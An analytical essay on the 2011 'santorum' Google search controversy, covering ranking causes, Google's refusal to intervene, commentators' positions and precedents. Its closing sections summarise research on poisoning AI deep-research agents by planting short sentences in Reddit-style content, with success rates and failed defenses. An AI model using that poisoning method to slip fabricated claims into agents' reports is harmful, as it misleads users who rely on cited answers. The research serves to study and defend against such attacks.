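Gillespie's last distinction is between coordinated political action and spam, which can be hard for a filter to tell apart. Without any filter, though, anyone could buy a high ranking. Google's list did include a fix for "some weaknesses in our spam protections", but nothing shows that Google ever treated the links from Savage's readers as spam. Gillespie reaches this distinction mainly through Panda, which was designed to detect thin content, not coordinated linking. If Panda lowered the splash page's ranking,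 it did so because the page was short, and a filter that rewards fuller pages will undervalue a joke that may need only one sentence.

The general argument doesn't depend on knowing why the site fell, since Google had to decide what counted as adult, official or spam whether or not any of those decisions moved Savage's page. But the cause does matter to the claim that a particular rule suppressed political speech. At most one or two of the three rules can have done so here, and perhaps none did if the site's duplicate pages were the main cause. Gillespie says that outsiders can't determine the cause and that Google's engineers might not know it either. He can fairly use the drop to illustrate the choices a search company makes, but it is poor evidence of the effect of any one choice.

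### After the drop

Savage's readers tried to restore the site's rank. In comments at The Stranger, the Seattle weekly that published his column, one told others to search for "santorum" on Google and click the site in the results. Another replied that clicking did little or nothing, and recommended linking to the site from a web page with suitable anchor text, since links in forum comments often carry a "no follow" command that tells search engines not to count them. Others suggested adding fresh text, changing the title from "Santorum" to "Definition of Santorum", and merging the splash page with the blog, which was close to Lakhani's diagnosis. One reader suggested SafeSearch was the cause and warned that more links wouldn't fix the problem.

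Readers couldn't agree on whether any of it was working. Within the same discussion, they reported the site or its blog in first, second, third and fourth place, and one could not find the splash page at all. Their comments are good evidence of what people believed about Google's algorithm, but they provide very little evidence about the ranking itself.

Savage said he didn't mind. "The damage is already done," he wrote in a post that GeekWire quoted. He argued that everyone now got the joke in a headline like "Santorum comes from behind in Alabama three-way" without looking anything up. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and he gave no figure for how many people knew the word. But the definition was still easy to find, because the top results included Urban Dictionary's entry and a Wikipedia article about the campaign.

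The splash page later returned to Google's first page. The Santorum campaign announced that its own site now ranked at the top, The Daily Beast's *Santorum's Google Problem Solved* (2012) reported on March 23. For *Did Rick Santorum Really Fix His 'Google Problem'?* (2012), Mashable logged out of all accounts, cleared the browser's cookies and searched again. The campaign site did outrank Savage's, but the Wikipedia article about the joke was first. Peter Pasi, a consultant to the campaign, credited traffic from major news sites. That traffic may explain the official site's rise in March better than it explains the splash page's sudden fall, which came after two months of heavy coverage.

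In January 2016, during his second run for president, Santorum told a debate audience to google him. Laura Packard, a Democratic digital consultant, did so and reported in *How Rick Santorum Got His Google Back* that Savage's site was halfway down the second page for "Rick Santorum". She called the results for the surname alone "still terrible". Packard doubted that Google had intervened. She thought old links might have disappeared as websites closed, or the page might have dropped in April 2015, when Google began ranking mobile-friendly sites higher in searches on phones.

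By 2024 the definition was no longer on spreadingsantorum.com. The address led to a general news site called Spreading Daily News, and santorum.com redirected there too.

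## Whether Google should have changed the results

When reporters asked Santorum during 2011 whether he wanted Google to remove Savage's site, he gave three different answers. First he said he would not ask. Gillespie suggests that he may have thought no one could intervene in the algorithm, or that a request would fail or backfire. Later he attacked both Savage and Google in a fundraising letter. A political ally had recommended something similar in February, calling the site "completely gross" but saying he thought Santorum could present it to voters as one of his "battle scars" (Roll Call, *Santorum Talks About Longtime Google Problem*, 2011).

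In September Santorum asked Google to change the results. The Los Angeles Times reported his complaint that "a responsible business" would not let this happen when it affected the country. He also suspected that Google would "get rid of it" if the target were Joe Biden.

Google refused to change the results. Its spokesperson called search results "a reflection of the content and information that is available on the web" and told Santorum to contact whoever ran the page, in this case Savage. Google removed results only in "very limited cases", such as illegal content and violations of its guidelines for websites. Gabriel Stricker, its head of global communications, told NPR (2012) that nobody at Google was making an editorial statement. He said that celebrities and politicians often made such requests, and that Google stuck to its algorithms unless a site incited violence or broke the law.

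Google had good reason to be careful about changing the results. It was then defending itself in Washington against charges that it skewed results to favor its own products. If it had edited a result because a candidate asked, it would have had trouble refusing similar requests from other candidates.

Google's explanation for not changing the results was weaker than the decision itself. Gillespie points out that Google wrote the guidelines, so it could have changed the result. Matt Cutts, who led Google's work against spam, had also said that the First Amendment protects search results, as Weinstein (2011) noted in *Santorum, Google, and Colbert*. That defense treats the ranking as Google's own speech, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the ranking only reflects what other people have published.

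### What the commentators wanted

The media critic Dan Kennedy argued in *Thinking about Rick Santorum's Google problem* that Google was failing at its main business. People search for "santorum" to learn about the candidate, he wrote, and anyone looking for Savage's page just wants to see what the fuss is about. He wanted Google to manually move the page below the first few results, but not remove it. The idea of a court ordering such a change horrified him. He compared search to Wikipedia, which he thought had become a better research tool as human supervision increased.

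James Joyner also wanted a correction, although he wrote that he would almost surely vote for Barack Obama over Santorum. In Outside the Beltway's *Rick Santorum Challenges Google*, he objected mainly to how the page had reached its rank. Google already lowered the rankings of sites that sold or traded links, and its business depended on people trusting the results. Joyner thought it was perfectly legitimate that an article listing Santorum's "12 Most Offensive Statements" was also among the top results, because no organized campaign had put it there.

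Chris Wilson, writing in Slate in July 2011, was more torn. He thought the result showed that Google was not working as intended, and that "a more perfect search engine would not be so easily gulled." But he also called the site a real political protest that had lasted eight years because many people agreed with it. He expected the problem to resolve itself within a few months, as links counted for less and more news about the candidate appeared. By early 2012 it had done so for searches for the candidate's full name, but not for searches for his surname alone.

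Noam Cohen of the New York Times was more concerned about the harm to Santorum. Google's defense relied on judging the algorithm separately from what it produced in a particular case, and Cohen found that this had "a particularly patronizing air" when the results hurt real people. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation, quoted him in *Google's Rick Santorum Problem* to disagree. Google had tested 13,000 changes to its algorithm in 2010, guided by human raters and data on user satisfaction. The institute thought it ridiculous to remove one result at a politician's request, and just as ridiculous to let regulators decide.

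Danny Sullivan of Search Engine Land made the best case for leaving the results alone. The site existed to protest Santorum's views on homosexuality, and those views became more relevant the closer he came to the presidency. Removing the page would have been the kind of political favor that Santorum accused Google of giving others. Sullivan worried about schoolchildren looking up a candidate, but parents and teachers could use the strict SafeSearch setting. He also thought Google should explain the result to searchers.

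Gillespie doesn't take a side. He writes that removing the site and leaving it in place would both have been political decisions, and that people would have seen them that way. He is right about the consequences, since either choice helped somebody in an election, but the reasons for the two choices could still differ. A company that refuses every candidate's request has a reason that doesn't depend on who the candidate is, but if it grants one, it needs to explain why it granted that one.

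### Whether the result was wrong

Stricker defended the result by saying that some people found Savage's site "to be the best answer to their question" and showed it by clicking on the site or linking to it. Gillespie sees two ways to read this. Google may care only about satisfying users, whatever "santorum" means. Or Stricker may have meant that for some people the word had become the name of the substance, which made Savage's page the correct answer.

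On the second reading, the ranking helped create the meaning it reflected. Links put the site at the top of the results, people who searched for the senator learned the definition there, and some of them later searched for it or passed it on. Google then counted their clicks and links as evidence that the site belonged there. Gillespie describes Google as responding to the popular meaning and being "indicative of it, constitutive of it, and proof of it, all at once."

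The loop is plausible, but clicks are poor evidence of how far it went. A common model in search research treats the chance of a click as the product of two others:

chance of a click = chance of noticing the result × chance of clicking on it once noticed

A raw count of clicks would favor whatever was already on top. Suppose 90 percent of searchers notice the first result, Savage's site, and 30 percent notice the fourth, the official site. If 20 percent of those who notice Savage's site click on it, it gets clicks from 18 percent of all searchers. If 40 percent of those who notice the official site click on it, it gets clicks from only 12 percent, despite having twice the click rate among people who notice it. With the positions swapped, the official site would get 36 percent and Savage's site 6 percent. These numbers are invented, and Google may well have corrected for position.

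Correcting for position doesn't show why people clicked, either. NPR reported that many people clicked the link every day to keep it first. Others had heard a comedian mention it and wanted to see whether it was there. The full definition also appeared under the link, so people could get the joke, or take offense, without clicking.

There is some evidence that the word had not caught on by the mid-2000s. *The New Partridge Dictionary of Slang and Unconventional English* (2006) used "santorum" as an example of a deliberately coined word. Its editors warned that anyone judging by print and the internet would wrongly assume it was in wide use. The concise edition a year later had no entry for it. Joyner argued similarly in 2011 that the story of somebody gaming Google had caught on, rather than the word. But neither the dictionary nor Joyner measured how people used the word in 2011, and a search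 engine has to handle searches about famous jokes as well as ordinary vocabulary.

One of Joyner's readers asked whether the actor Dick Van Dyke could complain that a search for "van dyke" brought up the beard first. The comparison shows that a person has no automatic right to the top result for their surname. But the beard's name is well established and nobody invented it to insult the actor, so the comparison doesn't show that Savage's page was the best result for "santorum".

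James Grimmelmann's view of search engines as advisers is more useful here. An adviser responds to a person's question by suggesting what is most relevant. Grimmelmann contrasts this view with two others in the legal debate, which treat a search engine as a neutral conduit or as an editor choosing what to publish.

If a search engine is an adviser, its first duty is to the person searching. Google would then have to show that its results helped people who typed "santorum". Santorum's embarrassment wouldn't be a reason to change the results, and Google couldn't defend them by saying that they reflected the web. Some searchers wanted the candidate, and most of the rest wanted to understand the joke. Kennedy was wrong to say that this second group wasn't looking for information, but even they may have been better off with the Wikipedia article about the campaign, which explained where the definition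 came from. In September 2011 that article ranked third, below the splash page and Santorum's own Wikipedia entry.

So the site probably belonged on the first page, but it's doubtful that it belonged first. Google could have settled the question by swapping the top results for a small random group of searchers and asking some of them beforehand what they were looking for. It could also have counted how many people saw the splash page and then searched again for "rick santorum". Google has never published such figures.

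### Google's earlier decisions

Those who wanted a correction disagreed about whether Google should make it by hand or through a general rule. Both sides could point to precedents.

| Search or site | What Google did to the ranking | Notice to searchers |
|---|---|---|
| "miserable failure" (Bush's biography) | Left it for years, then changed the general rules in 2007 | Yes, before the fix |
| "jew" (the antisemitic site JewWatch) | Refused to change it in 2004 | Yes |
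| Michelle Obama (a racist image, 2009) | First refused, then removed or demoted the image | Yes, according to Gillespie |
| J.C. Penney (irrelevant links) | Demoted the site for a time in 2011 | None reported |
| "santorum" | Refused to change it in 2011 | No |

Joyner cited the fix for "miserable failure" as proof that Google could deal with a well-known prank. But Google had changed its rules for all such pranks, and the same change removed pages about Michael Moore and Jimmy Carter from the results for that phrase, while articles about the prank stayed. Savage's site wasn't a Google bomb by Google's definition, and it kept its place in the results after the fix.

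The Michelle Obama case is the most awkward for Google. Gillespie writes that Google gave in to continued criticism and delisted the image, while Kennedy writes that it rewrote its algorithm. If Gillespie is right, Google had already made an exception for one prominent political figure because a result was offensive, and Santorum could fairly ask why he didn't get one. The cases did differ, since the image was racist abuse of someone who wasn't running for office, and it made no argument about anything she had said or done. But using those differences to justify an exception means judging content, which Google told Santorum it left to its algorithms.

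The precedents don't show a clear political bias. Google left a prank on a Republican president in place for about three years, but it also left an antisemitic site first for "jew". Bing also ranked Savage's site first. Five cases are too few to test for bias. A better test would use the requests from public figures that Stricker mentioned. If Google published them with each person's party, the complaint and the outcome, outsiders could check whether it treated similar requests alike.

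One advantage of a general rule is that Google can't easily bend it to help one politician, because the rule also moves thousands of other pages whose owners and readers will notice. But a company still chooses which problems deserve a rule. Sullivan acknowledged that questions about the Bush result had helped prompt the 2007 fix. A rule can also be so narrow that it amounts to a manual intervention. Comparing results before and after a change would show whether the rule had moved only one controversial page.

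Manual interventions can be easier to challenge than automatic changes. Google's current spam policy covers outside content placed on a well-known site to benefit from that site's ranking. If Google penalizes such content by hand, it notifies the site and lets the owner ask for reconsideration. The penalty applies only outside the European Economic Area. Inside it, Google may instead rank that part of the site separately from the rest. When an automatic change moved Savage's page, he had no decision to appeal.

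### Spam rules for AI answers

On May 15, 2026, Google extended the wording of its spam policy to AI-written answers in its search engine. Google's *Latest documentation updates* (2026) describes this as a clarification, and PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) notes that it added no new rules. But the definition of spam became broader. An earlier version covered "web content" designed to deceive users or to rank highly through manipulation. The current one covers "techniques", including attempts to manipulate AI responses, so the definition now fits a comment that someone plants on another person's page.

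The policy might not have settled the Santorum case. It defines link spam as links that people create "primarily for the purpose of manipulating search rankings", and most of its examples involve payment, trading or automation. A blogger who linked to Savage's site out of anger at Santorum doesn't fit any of them well, and Google couldn't tell the blogger's main purpose from the link alone.

Spam in AI answers can be even harder to identify, as Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) showed in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*. They studied AI agents that run many web searches and write a report with citations. Across 176 questions on 11 topics, the agents kept returning to the same Reddit threads and other pages that anyone can edit or comment on. An attacker could add a sentence to one of those pages without knowing what a user would ask.

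The researchers simulated this without posting anything online, by altering the search results that reached three open-source agents. In one example, a sentence recommending an invented restaurant, Sol Azteca, got it into a report on Mexican food in Austin. The table shows the results of planting about 13 words on a single page.

| Agent | Runs that retrieved the planted text | Share of those that named the fake | Share of all runs that named it |
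|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The last column is the product of the two before it, apart from rounding. An attacker has to get the text retrieved and then get the agent to repeat it, and each step fails fairly often.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for defenses. Blocking every site with user comments stops the attack, but it also removes honest advice. They tried this only on Co-STORM, where the average quality score fell only slightly, from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, but they argue that the score misses much of what personal experience adds. Another defense, discarding text that a language model rates as improbable, failed because the planted sentences were more fluent than real comments, so the filter would have removed the wrong ones. Comparing finished reports didn't help either, since a report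 with one fake recommendation looked much like a clean one. They also calculated the cost of having a language model screen each snippet, but they did not report how well it would work.

Search Engine Journal's *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* used these findings to question whether Google can enforce its policy. The connection is reasonable but indirect, because the researchers did not attack any Google product. For Google's agent, Gemini Deep Research, they only measured citations, 12.1 percent of which led to pages with user content. The threat is real, though. After an early version of the paper came out, moderators of a Reddit forum on medical supplements said people were already trying such attacks there.

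Google could easily have demoted Savage's site, which had a known owner and an open purpose, but deciding whether to do so was hard. The decision about Sol Azteca is easy because nobody defends fake restaurants, but Google would have to find one sentence in a long thread on a site it doesn't own. *GEOHunter* (2026) describes the same shift in commercial campaigns, which can publish on platforms that AI tools already treat as reliable instead of building sites and links. Google can't sensibly demote all of Reddit over one comment. According to Schwartz's *Google Updates User-Generated Spam Guidance To Specify Tools & More* (2026), Google expanded its guidance to platforms in October 2026 on preventing spam from their users, which leaves part of the work to the platforms.

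A modern version of Savage's campaign would combine both difficulties. Thousands of people could post sincere criticism of a politician on Reddit, partly in the hope that AI answers would repeat it. Search Engine Journal notes that nobody outside Google knows how it distinguishes earned mentions from engineered ones. Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*, reported that Google's AI summaries were citing fewer lists in which companies rank themselves first. That may be a sign of enforcement, but the drop could have other causes. Examples of what Google had penalized, including political ones, would be much better evidence.

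### Whether a notice would have been enough

Sullivan and Weinstein both proposed that Google leave the ranking alone and explain it. Google had done this for "miserable failure", with a message above the results that began "Why these results?" In it, Google acknowledged that the results might seem politically slanted and linked to an explanation on its blog. Google showed a similar message for "jew". Sullivan thought one for "santorum" was long overdue, because some searchers would assume that Google was promoting a political agenda. Santorum himself had suggested that it was.

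Google could easily have answered that suspicion with a notice, and it never explained publicly why "santorum" didn't get one. A notice would not have satisfied Kennedy, who wanted information about the candidate to appear at the top of the results, or Cohen, who worried about the harm to a real person. It might also have sent more people to the site, as Santorum's own complaints did.

Google would also have had to choose which results to explain. Weinstein wanted notices only for a few highly controversial results that seemed out of place and had already drawn public scrutiny. This limit favors people who can attract press coverage, and a private person with the same problem would probably get no notice. Still, a mistaken notice does much less damage than a mistaken removal, because everyone can still find the page and judge it. For "santorum" in 2011, a notice was the best option, at least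 until Google had evidence of what searchers wanted.

Google could test how well notices work by showing one to a random half of searchers, asking both groups why they thought the page ranked first, and comparing how many in each group clicked on the page. If the notice corrected people's beliefs about Google without sending many more of them to the site, Sullivan's proposal would look very good.

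Notices are harder to attach to AI answers, because an answer may mix a planted sentence with material from several honest sources. Google has added labels that give context for some Reddit material in its AI summaries. Readers can learn from a label that a restaurant recommendation came from a forum, but they still won't know whether the person who posted it had ever eaten there.
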